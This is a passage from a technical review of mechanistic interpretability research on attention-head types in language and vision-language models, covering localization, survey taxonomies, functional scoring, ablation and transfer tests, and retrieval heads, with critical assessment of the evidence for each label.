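Researchers can also define a head type in vision-language models by what it attends to, without a list of words. In *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that attend to the object a phrase refers to, and called them localization heads.

In such a model, a vision encoder turns the image into tokens, which go into a language model ahead of the text. Kang and colleagues measured the attention from the last text token to the image tokens, and required two things of a head. It had to give the image enough of its total attention (at least 24% on average in LLaVA-1.5-7B), and the attention had to be concentrated in one place. To measure concentration, they marked every patch with above-average attention and grouped marked patches that touch. If group $k$ contains a share $s_k$ of the marked patches,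 the spatial entropy is

$$H = -\sum_k s_k \log s_k$$

One group of 12 patches gives an entropy of 0, two groups of six give 0.69, and four groups of three give 1.39. For each of 1,000 image-phrase pairs, the researchers listed the ten heads with the lowest entropy, then ranked heads by how often they appeared on these lists.

Higher-ranked heads also overlapped more with the correct object, with rank correlations above 0.7 in every model tested. This is good evidence for the label because the ranking procedure does not use the object's location. Combining the attention maps of three heads was enough to draw a box around the object. On RefCOCO, a standard test, LLaVA-1.5-7B placed the box correctly for 86.5% of phrases, compared with 87.0% for Shikra-7B, which was trained for this task, and 65.0% for the best earlier method without training.

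Kang and colleagues found such heads in all ten models they tested. Most models outlined objects best with three heads, and the average score fell from 67.1 with three to 58.9 with five. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, accuracy was 87.2% when they selected heads by both attention to the image and entropy, but 23.9% with attention alone and 31.3% with entropy alone. Accuracy also fell, to 67.4%, when they chose the three best heads separately for each image instead of using the same three throughout. A head's attention can be concentrated in a single image by chance, so consistency across many images is an important part of the definition.

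The criteria still don't guarantee that a head picks the right object. When LLaVA-1.5-13B was asked for the third banana from the right, it failed, and one of its localization heads attended to both the third and the fourth. These results come from the attention maps of an unmodified model, so they show that the heads locate objects, but not whether the model needs them to answer questions about those objects.

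### Types shared with language models

Positional heads are the strongest candidate for a type that language and vision transformers share. Offset local heads are the two-dimensional counterpart of BERT's previous-token and next-token heads, and can attend up or down as well as left or right. They form under all six kinds of training that Walmer and colleagues compared.

Heads for numbers and colors also seem to recur, but the evidence from LLaVA and CLIP is not fully independent because both models learned from text. The LLaVA heads that Basile and colleagues studied belong to a language model that was later trained on images, so they may have had their roles before that training. CLIP's image encoder is a separate network, but it learned from captions. TEXTSPAN needs a text encoder that shares the image model's embedding space, so researchers cannot apply it directly to DINO or MAE to test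 whether a model trained only on images also develops a number head.

Localization heads resemble the BERT head that links mentions of the same person or thing, since both connect an expression to what it refers to. Induction heads have no obvious counterpart in an image encoder, because their definition depends on raising the probability of the next token, and an encoder that represents a whole image at once doesn't predict a next token.

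Other types depend on how the model was trained. Large ViTs developed local heads in their early layers only when the training dataset was large. Local heads in the last layers appeared only in models trained by reconstruction, and the scattered patterns only in models trained with categories or captions. A catalogue of late heads based on a supervised ViT would therefore describe MAE badly, even though the two models have the same architecture.

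## Surveys that sort heads by cognitive stage

By 2024, researchers had named dozens of head types, mostly in papers about one task or one model. Zheng and colleagues collected these names in a survey of decoders and sorted them into four stages of problem solving. The survey contains no new experiments, so each placement depends on what the original study found and how well the survey describes that finding.

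### Four stages of problem solving

Suppose a newspaper subscription costs $80, and someone asks for the price after a 45% discount. In the survey's terms, knowledge recalling retrieves what the model learned in training, such as what a discount is. In-context identification finds the relevant parts of the prompt, which are $80 and 45%. Latent reasoning combines this information to get 44, and expression preparation turns the result into an answer in words.

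In the 2025 version in the journal *Patterns*, Zheng and colleagues say that models of human problem solving inspired these stages. The first, the object-attribute-relation model, represents knowledge as a graph. In this model, a person builds a small graph of the objects in a problem, combines that graph with existing knowledge to search for solutions, and repeats the search if none is good enough. The second model, ACT-R, has five modules. Perception passes information to working memory, which gets if-then rules from procedural memory and facts from declarative memory. A motor module then carries out the chosen action.

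The four stages follow these models only loosely. For example, ACT-R keeps facts and rules in separate memories, while the survey has one stage for all recalled knowledge. An earlier version of the survey had the same four stages without mentioning either model, so the scheme doesn't depend on them.

The evidence for comparing heads to the brain is thin. The survey's published version lists studies that found parallels between language models and people, but most of these parallels, such as a tendency to remember the first and last items better, concern whole models rather than heads. The survey cites *The Geometry of Concepts* for the claim that heads specialize like brain regions, but that paper studies sparse autoencoder features.

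### The head types in each stage

The table lists the main types. Zheng and colleagues divide in-context identification into structure, syntax and meaning.

| Stage | Head types |
|---|---|
| Knowledge recalling | Memory, constant, single letter, negative |
| In-context identification: structure | Previous-token, rare-word, duplicate token, retrieval |
| In-context identification: syntax | Syntactic, subword merge, name mover, backup name mover, negative name mover, letter mover |
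| In-context identification: meaning | Context, content gatherer, sentiment summarizer, semantic induction, subject, relation |
| Latent reasoning | Induction, in-context, function-vector, summary reader, truthfulness, accuracy, vulnerable, correct letter, iteration, successor |
| Expression preparation | Mixed, amplification, correct, coherence, faithfulness |

Of these 35 types, 26 belong to the two middle stages. Zheng and colleagues say this is because researchers have mostly studied how models use context. The counts therefore don't show how a model's heads are distributed among the stages.

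Memory heads and context heads come from a 2024 study by Jin and colleagues, which used prompts that contradict what a model has learned. Memory heads supply the learned answer, and context heads supply the one in the prompt. This pair fits the first two stages well because the study already separated recalled knowledge from information in the prompt.

Negative heads fit less well. Yu, Song and colleagues found them in 2024 by studying yes-or-no questions that models answer "No" too often. They scored each head by its attention to the words "Yes" and "No" in the prompt:

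$$\text{NAS} = \sum_i \left(a_{i,\text{Yes}} + a_{i,\text{No}}\right)\log\frac{a_{i,\text{No}}}{a_{i,\text{Yes}}}$$

A position that gives "Yes" 10% of its attention and "No" 30% adds 0.4 × log 3, or about 0.44, to the score. If the weights are reversed, it adds −0.44. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the bias comes from negative expressions in the training data, so they classify these heads under knowledge recalling. The score measures only attention to two words in the prompt, so it does not show that the head retrieves anything from training.

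Some types work in pairs across stages. Tigges and colleagues reported in 2023 that sentiment summarizers move information from words such as "fantastic" to a later position, where summary readers use it to determine the sentiment. The researchers tested candidate heads on short film reviews. They took the difference between a model's activations on positive and negative reviews as a sentiment direction, then added this direction to a head's activation to see how the output changed.

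Iteration heads, which Cabannes and colleagues described in 2024, give a clearer example of two stages. The task is to say whether the digits in a string such as 001011 have an odd or even sum. The model starts by writing "even" for no digits, then writes a new answer as it adds each digit. For the last step, it needs the sixth digit, 1, and the previous answer, "even", which together make "odd". A mover head first brings the position of the end-of-input marker to the current token. The iteration head uses this to find the right digit. Finding the position fits in-context identification, and the step-by-step update fits latent reasoning. But this example comes from a small model that the researchers trained for such tasks.

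Within latent reasoning, the survey distinguishes task recognition, where the labels have a clear meaning, such as "positive" and "negative", from task learning, where the model has to work out an arbitrary link between examples and labels. Zheng and colleagues put function-vector heads under task recognition and induction heads under task learning. This division fits Yin and Steinhardt's later finding that the two types of head matter for different abilities.

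The stage also includes types that describe how a head relates to the quality of the answer, rather than a kind of reasoning. Truthfulness and accuracy heads are associated with right answers. Vulnerable heads react too strongly to certain inputs and lead to wrong answers. A head could belong to one of these types and also be an induction head.

### The order of the stages

Zheng and colleagues connect the stages to a model's depth. For GPT-2 small, they divide the 12 layers into shallow, middle and deep groups of four and map the stages to these groups. They allow that people and models can return to an earlier stage, and that a simple task may need no expression preparation because the reasoning stage already produces a usable output.

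The order is so loose that few results could contradict it, but entries in the survey itself fit it poorly. The published version places memory heads in shallow and middle layers and the other three recalling types in middle layers. In Chinchilla, the second-stage content gatherers act before the first-stage constant and single letter heads.

The IOI circuit (the heads GPT-2 small uses to pick the right name in a sentence about two people) also reverses the order. Its induction heads, which the survey labels latent reasoning, are in layers 5 and 6. Its name movers, which the survey labels in-context identification, come later, in layers 9 and 10. The scheme allows a circuit to return to an earlier stage, but the simpler explanation is that the survey puts name movers in the wrong stage.

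### Where the labels come from

The labels rest on very different evidence. The table shows one study that the survey cites for each type, though some types have further sources. The truthfulness heads come from Li and colleagues, while García-Carrasco and colleagues found letter movers by studying how GPT-2 completes acronyms.

| Head type | Stage | Source | Model | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
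| Single letter | Recalling | Lieberum and colleagues | Chinchilla | Direct effect on the answer, attention patterns |
| Rare-word | Identification | Voita and colleagues | Translation encoders | Relevance scores, attention maps |
| Previous-token | Identification | Olsson and colleagues | GPT-style decoders | Attention score |
| Name mover | Identification | Wang and colleagues | GPT-2 small | Path patching, ablation, OV weights |
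| Letter mover | Identification | García-Carrasco and colleagues | GPT-2 | Circuit tracing |
| Semantic induction | Identification | Ren and colleagues | InternLM2-1.8B | Relation index |
| Subject | Identification | Chughtai and colleagues | Pythia-2.8b | Direct logit attribution |
| Induction | Reasoning | Olsson and colleagues | GPT-style decoders | Scores on random tokens, ablation in small models |
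| Iteration | Reasoning | Cabannes and colleagues | Small purpose-built models | Analysis of a simplified model |
| Truthfulness | Reasoning | Li and colleagues | LLaMA models | Probing |
| Mixed | Preparation | Chughtai and colleagues | Pythia-2.8b | Direct logit attribution |
| Amplification | Preparation | Lieberum and colleagues | Chinchilla | Attention patterns, late position |

Probing means training a classifier on a head's output, in this case to tell true answers from false ones. If the classifier succeeds, the output contains information about truth, but the head does not necessarily use that information or pass it on. The evidence for name movers is much stronger, because Wang and colleagues established where these heads attend, what they write and how they affect the answer. "Amplification head", by contrast, was only a hypothesis in the original paper.

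Zheng and colleagues list the methods behind many head types, but in separate tables organized by paper. They divide the methods into "modeling-free" ones, such as ablation and patching, and "modeling-required" ones, such as probing and training a simplified transformer. They also count calculating a score from attention weights as "modeling-required", because they regard a score as a mathematical model. This division doesn't sort the methods by what they can establish.

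The division has also confused later readers. *Unveiling Visual Perception in Language Models* (2024) uses the same two groups but classes attention scores as modeling-free. Its example is the score for negative heads, a score that Zheng and colleagues put in the other group.

### Encoder heads in a decoder survey

Although Zheng and colleagues leave out studies of BERT, several of their syntactic and structural types draw on older research. The rare-word head comes directly from Voita and colleagues' work on translation encoders. For the positional, subword-merge and syntactic types, a later version of the survey also cites translation and BERT research, including Raganato and Tiedemann's study of translation encoders, Chen and colleagues' study of BERT's training, and *Adaptively Sparse Transformers*, which changed the attention formula.

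There is also evidence for some of these types in decoders. Olsson and colleagues measured previous-token heads in GPT-style models, and a 2024 study of information flow in language models by Ferrando and Voita reports positional and subword merge heads. The case for rare-word heads is weaker, because the only study the survey cites for them looked at encoders trained to translate. Those encoders could attend to later tokens, and their output went to a separate decoder. A head that picks out rare words might be useful there for reasons that don't apply to a model that predicts the next token.

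Readers can easily miss this difference once the rare-word label appears in a list of decoder heads. *Unveiling Visual Perception in Language Models* describes previous-token, rare-word and syntactic heads as part of how large language models work, and adds that rare-word heads help identify meaningful details in a text. Voita and colleagues found that the rare-word head was highly relevant to translation, but their results do not establish that such heads identify meaningful details in large language models.

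### The survey's account of the IOI task

Zheng and colleagues use the IOI task to show how heads from all four stages work together. Their example is a sentence in which John buys flowers for Mary.

| Stage | What the survey describes | What Wang and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling | Subject and relation heads attend to "Mary" and "bought flowers for", so the model recalls that the answer is a name | Neither type is in the circuit |
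| Identification | Duplicate token heads find "John", and name movers attend to both names | Name movers act near the end and attend mostly to "Mary" |
| Identification and reasoning | Previous-token and induction heads attend to "John", and inhibition heads lower its logit | Inhibition heads mainly change where the name movers attend |
| Preparation | Amplification heads raise the logit of "Mary" | Name movers raise it |

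Chughtai and colleagues found the subject and relation heads in Pythia-2.8b while studying factual recall, and the amplification heads were found in Chinchilla on multiple-choice questions. Nobody found these types in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit. Chughtai and colleagues noted that measuring the logit difference could have hidden relation heads there, but that possibility isn't evidence that the circuit contains them.

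The account also changes what the original heads do. Name movers appear early, before the inhibition heads that steer them, and amplification heads take over their main role. The account omits the negative and backup name movers. Because Zheng and colleagues put the name movers in the second stage, only head types borrowed from other studies fill the first and last stages, so the example illustrates the framework but does not test it.

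### Heads in doubtful places

Name movers belong under expression preparation by the survey's own definition, which covers heads that strengthen the information the model should output. Wang and colleagues found that these heads directly raise the name's logit. Zheng and colleagues classify them as syntactic because they carry names to the last position, which reasonably describes where the information goes but omits their direct effect on the output.

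Negative name movers lower a name's logit, but they don't block the name movers from copying it. Zheng and colleagues wrongly describe these heads as keeping names from reaching the last position.

Zheng and colleagues list subject heads and memory heads under different stages, although both retrieve facts that the prompt does not contain. Their IOI example contradicts this list by placing subject heads in the knowledge recalling stage.

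Zheng and colleagues place subject heads in the in-context identification stage and mixed heads in the last stage, expression preparation. They say mixed heads gather what earlier heads have written. However, both types come from a study by Chughtai and colleagues, who separated them only by a cutoff on a ratio. A head just above the cutoff therefore falls under in-context identification and one just below it under expression preparation.

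The heads from Chinchilla are even more scattered, with two of Lieberum and colleagues' four groups in the survey's first stage, one in the third and one in the fourth. The survey lists the uniform heads as "constant heads" and describes them as capturing all possible answers. These heads attend to letters in the prompt, so it's hard to see what knowledge they recall.

### What the survey is good for

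Zheng and colleagues concede that their stages may overlap and "may not be perfectly orthogonal", so the stages can't be treated as a strict taxonomy. They attribute the possible overlap to scattered research that mostly studies individual heads and lacks a rigorous general framework.

They also name four limits of the research they review:

- Researchers have mostly studied simple tasks, so it is unclear whether a circuit for one task applies to others.
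- They have tested many head types in only a few models, or only in toy models.
- They have rarely studied how heads work together.
- They have little theory to show that an observed mechanism isn't a coincidence.

The first point is too strong for one of its examples. Zheng and colleagues cite the IOI and Colored Objects circuits as untested on other tasks, but Merullo and colleagues compared the two circuits and found that they shared most of their heads. The second point applies to the survey itself, since it lists head types from toy models, translation encoders and language models together.

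The scheme is more useful as an index. A researcher can use it to quickly find the names of heads that might matter for sentiment or multiple-choice questions, along with the original papers. The survey also notes some synonyms, such as "previous head" and "positional head", and collects the datasets that researchers used to find particular types. An index can list a name mover under both identification and preparation, even if it fits neither perfectly, as long as readers don't treat a heading as a finding about the head.

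### Measuring eight functions in the same models

Scoring every head on every function with the same test is one way to avoid uneven evidence. Ma and colleagues did this in six models from the Llama, Qwen and Yi families. Four of their functions involve finding and understanding information: retrieving it from the text, recalling knowledge, understanding meaning, and understanding grammar. The other four are calculation, logical reasoning, inference and decision-making.

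This list resembles the survey's first three stages, and the two works are not independent. Ma and colleagues cite the survey, and both works cite the same book on ACT-R. When Ma and colleagues asked a language model to label questions by function, they told it that knowledge recall corresponds to the memory head.

#### How the heads got their scores

The researchers began with 750 questions from five sets of reasoning problems. GPT-4o split each question into steps that needed only one function. In the subscription example, finding $80 and 45% in the text counts as retrieval, and calculating the $36 discount counts as mathematics. Three people checked the steps and labels, which left 570 questions with 3,402 steps.

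For each step, the researchers averaged every head's output over up to five important tokens of the model's answer. They trained a classifier to predict the function from these outputs, and it was right for 75% to 85% of new steps, depending on the model. A head's importance for a function $c$ is its average contribution to the classifier's score $\hat{y}_c$:

$$I_h^{(c)} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \hat{y}_c}{\partial x_h} \cdot x_h\right]$$

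Here $x_h$ contains the head's output. The first factor measures how strongly the classifier responds to a change in $x_h$, and multiplying by $x_h$ gives more weight to larger outputs.

The score has two weaknesses. Calculation steps usually end in a number, while retrieval steps usually end in words from the question, so a head whose output merely changes when the model writes digits could look like a calculation head. The method also adds the average output of the whole layer to each head's data, so a head may score well because of information from other heads in the layer.

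#### How sparse the functions are

Ma and colleagues describe the functions as sparse, meaning that each depends on few heads. They report that fewer than 7% of heads in Llama-3.1-8B had an importance score above 0.001 across the functions. To choose heads for their main comparison, they sorted the scores for each function and kept the heads before the point where the curve flattens. The resulting sets ranged from 59 of the model's 1,024 heads for calculation to 142 for logical reasoning.

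The eight sets have 828 heads in total, counting a head once for each set it is in. If the sets don't overlap, about 81% of the model's heads have a function, so the model is not sparse. If they overlap a great deal, many heads have several functions, which conflicts with the assumption that each head has one. Ma and colleagues do not count how many heads the sets share. If eight sets of these sizes were chosen at random, about 190 heads would be in two or more, so some overlap is likely even if the functions are unrelated.

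Their other results suggest that the overlap is not random. When they plotted heads by rank on the eight functions, the heads for logical reasoning, inference and decision-making were close together, while calculation heads formed a separate group in Llama and Qwen. The model may use similar heads for the three functions, or the labels may divide one ability into three. *Investigating The Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models*, a parallel study, warns that eight predefined functions may not cover everything the models can do.

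#### What happened when researchers suppressed the heads

To test the scores, Ma and colleagues reduced the selected heads' output almost to zero and compared the model's answers before and after. They repeated this with the same number of randomly chosen heads. The table gives the percentage of answers that stayed largely the same, so a lower number means more damage. It includes the clearest results and some exceptions.

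| Model | Function | Random heads suppressed | Selected heads suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Retrieval | 84.7 | 8.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Decision-making | 90.9 | 4.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Calculation | 83.1 | 66.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Calculation | 69.7 | 80.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Logical reasoning | 20.3 | 21.9 |
| Yi-1.5-6B | Knowledge recall | 38.4 | 41.4 |

The evidence for retrieval is strong, since suppressing the selected heads did far more damage than suppressing random ones in all six models. The results for other functions are less consistent. In the last three rows, suppressing random heads did slightly or clearly more damage. Random suppression also changed about 80% of Qwen3-8B's logical reasoning answers, so the drop from suppressing the selected heads is weak evidence about their role.

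In another test, the researchers suppressed the retrieval heads throughout a multi-step problem, and accuracy on the later calculation, inference and decision steps fell to zero. They interpret this as a hierarchy in which basic functions support advanced ones. This is plausible, since a model cannot calculate a discount if it cannot find the price. But they did not compare the result with suppressing random heads, so general damage to the model could explain part of the drop.

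The results on separate tasks are similar. Llama-3.1-8B answered 28 of 49 questions about short passages correctly, and none after the researchers suppressed its retrieval heads. On 100 school mathematics problems, suppressing calculation heads reduced correct answers from 82 to 38. With these heads suppressed, one model still set out the correct method for solving a pair of equations but multiplied 27 by 4 and got 100, as we'd expect if the heads help with arithmetic.

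Strengthening heads gave weaker evidence that they have separate functions. The researchers did this by shifting the heads' outputs toward their average on correct answers. Strengthening the calculation heads raised the number of problems Llama-3.1-8B solved from 82 to 84 out of 100, and strengthening the heads for understanding meaning had the same effect.

Ma and colleagues can compare functions more fairly than the survey can, because they apply the same test to every head. But they chose the eight functions in advance, so their test cannot show whether a different set of categories would describe the heads better.

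### Other ways to organize the findings

*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) avoids the problem of stages by organizing research around questions. It distinguishes studies of features, circuits and universality (whether the same features or circuits occur in other models and tasks). Its only paragraph on head types lists negative, previous-token, duplicate token, copying, induction and successor heads without dividing them into classes.

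Most of the detail is in a table that lists each circuit's task, components and model. The greater-than circuit in GPT-2 small, for example, has eight heads and four feed-forward networks. In Llama-3-8B, researchers traced addition, subtraction and division to six heads each and multiplication to 20, along with all the feed-forward networks in every case. The table shows that each result concerns one task in one model, and that heads do only part of the computation.

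Rai and colleagues also describe the IOI study more accurately, although they mistakenly call John the direct object. They follow the researchers from choosing the task to finding the 26 heads, then explain how the attention patterns of head 9.9 suggested it was a name mover and how its OV weights confirmed this. This makes the strength of the evidence clear. Their survey includes far fewer head types, so it is less convenient for someone who wants a list of all known ones.

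The two surveys also treat older research differently. Rai and colleagues count any attempt to describe a model's internals as mechanistic interpretability and urge researchers to use more related work from outside the field. Zheng and colleagues set BERT studies aside as outdated but keep some of those studies' labels. Rai and colleagues' approach makes it easier to check where a label came from.

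Researchers can also classify heads without a theory of cognition. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) sorts the attention of all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B into 12 operations, such as attending to the current token, the previous token or the target of an induction head. The study used 102,400 attending positions from 100 texts of 2,048 tokens each. It excluded attention to sinks, the tokens that heads attend to when they have nothing useful to retrieve, much as heads in BERT attend to SEP.

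Almost every head mixed several operations. For the median head, the most common operation accounted for less than a quarter of the attention that did not go to sinks, so a label naming only that operation would leave out the rest.

The median head may still have only one role. A head that links pronouns to nouns would attend to a word two tokens back in one sentence and twenty back in another, so its attention would count toward different operations even though its role stayed the same. The 12 operations describe distance and position better than function, but every head is measured the same way in the same model, so it is possible to see how much of a head's attention a label covers.

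## Tests of head roles on new prompts, new models and practical uses

Most head labels come from one set of prompts, often in one model. A label is more useful if it also predicts what the head does on prompts for other tasks, when other heads are missing, or when engineers build a system that relies on it. Another test is whether the same type of head appears in models from different companies.

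### Four kinds of evidence for one role

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, separates four findings that researchers often run together:

- Necessity: removing the head damages a behavior.
- Decodability: a simple classifier can tell from the head's output what the prompt asks for.
- Repair: after ablation, restoring the head's normal output on the same prompt undoes the damage.
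- Transfer: moving the head's output into a prompt that asks for something else makes the model do what the original prompt asked for.

Quirke tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B) on short questions about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and clock times, with factual questions as a control. To choose heads, Quirke set each head's output to zero and measured how far the log probability of the right answer fell. If $\Delta_f(h)$ is the fall on question type $f$ after removing head $h$, the head's selectivity is

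$$s_h = \Delta_{\text{target}}(h) - \max_{f \neq \text{target}} \Delta_f(h)$$

The five most selective heads for each question type in each model formed a set, giving 18 sets. Disabling the heads in a set clearly harmed performance on its own question type more than on the others for 13 of the 18. No head belonged to two sets within a model, partly because the formula gives a head that matters equally for two question types a selectivity of zero or less for both.

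A classifier could identify the question type from the combined output of a set of selected heads 76% to 93% of the time. This is weak evidence that the selected heads are special, because the classifier did at least as well with random heads from the same layers.

### A head for clock times

The results for clock times in Qwen initially look like good evidence that the five selected heads have a specialized role. Removing them lowered the log probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats, which divides its probability by about 6.5. The largest fall on the other question types was 0.486 nats.

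Quirke then removed only the leading head, 0.0. Restoring its normal output at the question positions repaired 82% of the damage, while restoring it at the answer positions repaired 6%. The head therefore matters mainly while the model processes the question, as we would expect if it detected whether to add or subtract.

The transfer test contradicts that interpretation. Quirke took the output of head 0.0 from an addition question, such as the time three hours after 5:00, and put it into a matching subtraction question, such as the time three hours before 5:00. This raised the log probability of the addition answer by 1.209. But when both questions asked for the same operation, the transfer raised the log probability of the source question's answer by 1.338. Wrong and even impossible answers also became more likely. The head's output seems to contain general information about the prompt,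 and the test gives no evidence of a separate instruction to add.

Other heads that repaired their own prompts also failed to transfer an operation:

| Model | Questions | Head | Share repaired from the question | Change in source answer after transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Times | 0.0 | 0.82 | +1.209 |
| Llama | Digits | 0.5 | 1.00 | +0.001 |
| Llama | Comparison | 8.11 | 0.95 | −0.210 |
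| Llama | Comparison | 6.4 | 1.04 | −0.015 |
| Mistral | Dates | 25.12 | 1.02 | +0.001 |
| Mistral | Comparison | 8.1 | 0.95 | +0.126 |

Head 8.1 in Mistral had a small positive effect, but control transfers between questions with the same relation had a similar one.

"Arithmetic head" would be the wrong name for head 23.12 in Qwen, even though it was the most selective head for arithmetic and restoring it at the answer positions repaired all the damage. When the model wrote out its answers, removing the head spoiled 9.2% of the arithmetic answers and 10.0% of the answers to another question type.

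### What a failed transfer can show

A failed transfer is informative only if the method can detect a successful one. To check this, Quirke added a function vector (a vector that represents a task) to Qwen prompts that left the task open, which raised the success rate from 26.7% to 80.0%. But the same vector never changed the answer when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task. The head tests were similarly hard, because the second prompt already specified an operation.

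Quirke also trained three small models to add and subtract digits. One developed a compact signal for the operation in its residual stream, and changing that signal made the model switch operations 94% of the time, compared with 33% for the best random change. The other two developed no such signal, so Quirke could not test the method on them. The result shows that the method can override an operation in one toy model, but not that it would detect a portable signal from a single head in a large model.

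The study is also limited by having one author and only 25 questions per type. The full set of transfer controls covers about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question type, and many transfer results for heads lack confidence intervals.

The test also suits some labels better than others. A name mover copies whichever name it attends to. If its output on one prompt contains "Mary", moving that output to another prompt transfers "Mary" but not the ability to copy, which is in the head's weights. The failed transfers count against labels such as "addition head", which imply that the head's output determines what task the rest of the model performs, but not against labels for how a head selects and copies tokens.

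### Two searches for the same concept

The method used to select heads can determine which ones researchers find, even when they agree on what they are looking for. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) compared two ways of finding heads that represent a relation between words, such as "opposite of". It tested seven relations in four models from the Llama and Qwen families, presenting each relation as open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions.

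For the first search, they used the activation patching test for function-vector heads, which measures how much a head's output raises the probability of the right answer. For the second, they measured whether a head's outputs are similar whenever two prompts use the same relation. If $v_i$ is the head's output on prompt $i$, and $m_{ij}$ is 1 when prompts $i$ and $j$ share a relation and 0 otherwise, the score is

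$$\text{similarity score} = \rho\big(\cos(v_i, v_j),\ m_{ij}\big)$$

Here $\rho$ is the rank correlation over all pairs of prompts. Suppose there are four prompts: an open question and a multiple-choice question about antonyms, and one of each about translation. If a head's outputs have a similarity of 0.9 for the two pairs that share a relation and 0.1 for the other four pairs, the head scores 1. If the two pairs with a similarity of 0.9 are instead those that share a format, the head scores −0.5.

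The top 20 lists from the two searches shared between zero and four heads, depending on the model. Opiełka and colleagues conclude that the heads that drive the answer are largely distinct from those that represent the relation in the same way across formats. This is right for the top heads, but the two scores are still related. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 heads, the top 100 lists shared 28 heads, whereas two random lists of that size would share about 10.

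The summed outputs of the top heads from each search differed in practice. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B prompts that mixed antonyms with translations into French and ended with "salty". Without an added vector, the model favored the French word. The table shows which token gained the most probability, in percentage points, when they added a vector for "antonym" taken from prompts in various formats.

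| Source of the vector | Heads chosen by patching | Heads chosen by similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| Open questions in French | start of a French word, +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple-choice questions | opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

The heads chosen by patching mix the relation with the format, so their multiple-choice vector promotes the bracket that starts an answer such as "(b)". The heads chosen by similarity had more consistent effects, but did little on prompts with no examples of the relation. The researchers multiplied both kinds of vector by 10 for this model, so the numbers don't measure how strongly the heads act in normal use.

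As a further check, Opiełka and colleagues patched head outputs from one format into another. None of the top five heads from the similarity search was among the five that most raised the probability of the right answer. In two of the six format combinations, though, no head raised it by more than about 2 percentage points, so those rankings mean little. An "antonym head" could be a head that makes the model produce antonyms or a head whose output identifies antonyms in any format, and the best examples of each are mostly different heads.

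### Roles that depend on the other heads

Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, did not search for a particular kind of computation. They multiplied the output of every head by a gate $G_h$ between 0 and 1, kept the model's weights fixed, and adjusted the gates to minimize

$$L(G) = -\sum \log P(y \mid x, G) \;-\; \lambda \sum_h \sigma^{-1}(G_h)$$

The first term is the model's loss on the correct text $y$ for each prompt $x$. In the second term, $\sigma^{-1}$ increases with the gate and is clipped so that it cannot dominate. The researchers first fitted the gates with $\lambda = 0$. Starting from those values, they fitted the gates once with a positive $\lambda$, which pushes them open and gives $G^+$, and once with a negative $\lambda$, which pushes them shut and gives $G^-$.

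Comparing the two results separates heads that matter from heads whose gates merely follow the pressure. These three heads are invented:

| Head | $G^+$ | $G^-$ | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | 0.94 | Facilitating: stays open under pressure to close |
| B | 0.05 | 0.02 | Interfering: stays closed under pressure to open |
| C | 0.98 | 0.03 | Irrelevant: follows the pressure |

Facilitation is $G^-$, interference is $1 - G^+$, and irrelevance is $G^+(1 - G^-)$, which is 0.95 for head C. These labels describe a head's effect on a task, and Nam and colleagues acknowledge that the labels don't explain what the head computes.

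The labels were unstable when Nam and colleagues fitted the gates ten times for each task, changing only the random seed. The table shows the percentage of heads in Llama-3.1-8B with a score of at least 0.5.

| Task | Facilitating in all runs | Facilitating in any run | Interfering in all runs | Interfering in any run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 1.4 | 68.5 | 0.0 | 59.2 |
| Common sense | 18.7 | 60.3 | 0.6 | 22.2 |
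| Mathematics | 25.3 | 75.0 | 1.0 | 21.2 |

For syntax, the two "any run" figures add up to 127.7%, so at least 27.7% of heads counted as facilitating in one run and interfering in another. Mathematics had a larger stable core, perhaps because solving a problem in several steps requires more of the model.

Redundancy could explain part of this, since chance may decide which of two interchangeable heads keeps its gate open. A head can also hinder the task when its usual counterpart is missing. For example, a copy suppression head might help only when other heads copy too much. Nam and colleagues conclude that a model contains several overlapping circuits, each sufficient for the task, and that a head's role depends on which circuit is active.

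Some of the variation may come from the fitting procedure instead, since many gate settings could work about equally well. The circuits also run with many of the model's heads switched off, and a head may have a different effect in the intact model. Either way, a label from a single run is weak evidence of a fixed role.

Some distinctions between groups of heads carried over to new tasks. Nam and colleagues used five tasks to fit gates that preserved a model's ability to infer a task from examples while removing its ability to follow a written instruction. They then tested the gates on a sixth task, turning singular nouns into plurals. Accuracy fell from 98% to 92% with examples and from 98% to 0% with instructions. When they fitted gates to do the reverse, accuracy with examples fell to 0%, but accuracy with instructions also fell, to 21%. The two abilities depend on partly different heads,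 and how well they can be separated varies with the task and the direction of the test.

### Retrieval heads in four model families

Of the head types that researchers have looked for in many models, retrieval heads are the best tested. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) searched for them with the needle-in-a-haystack test in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*. They inserted a sentence (the needle), such as one about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park, into a long, unrelated text and asked a question that the sentence answers.

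As the model writes each word of the answer, a head gets credit if its largest attention weight falls on that same word in the needle. If $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ the set of tokens for which head $h$ gets credit, then

$$\text{retrieval score} = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

A head that gets credit for nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged each head's scores over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and called it a retrieval head if its average was above 0.1. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026), a paper on improving such heads, uses the same test.

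In Llama, Yi, Qwen and Mistral models, 3% to 6% of heads passed the threshold, while 45% to 73% scored zero. Removing the top 50 heads reduced the score on new needle tests to below 50 in every model, while removing random heads reduced it much less. With some of the top heads removed, a model might give only some details from the needle, such as the sandwich but not the park, and with more removed, it made up an answer.

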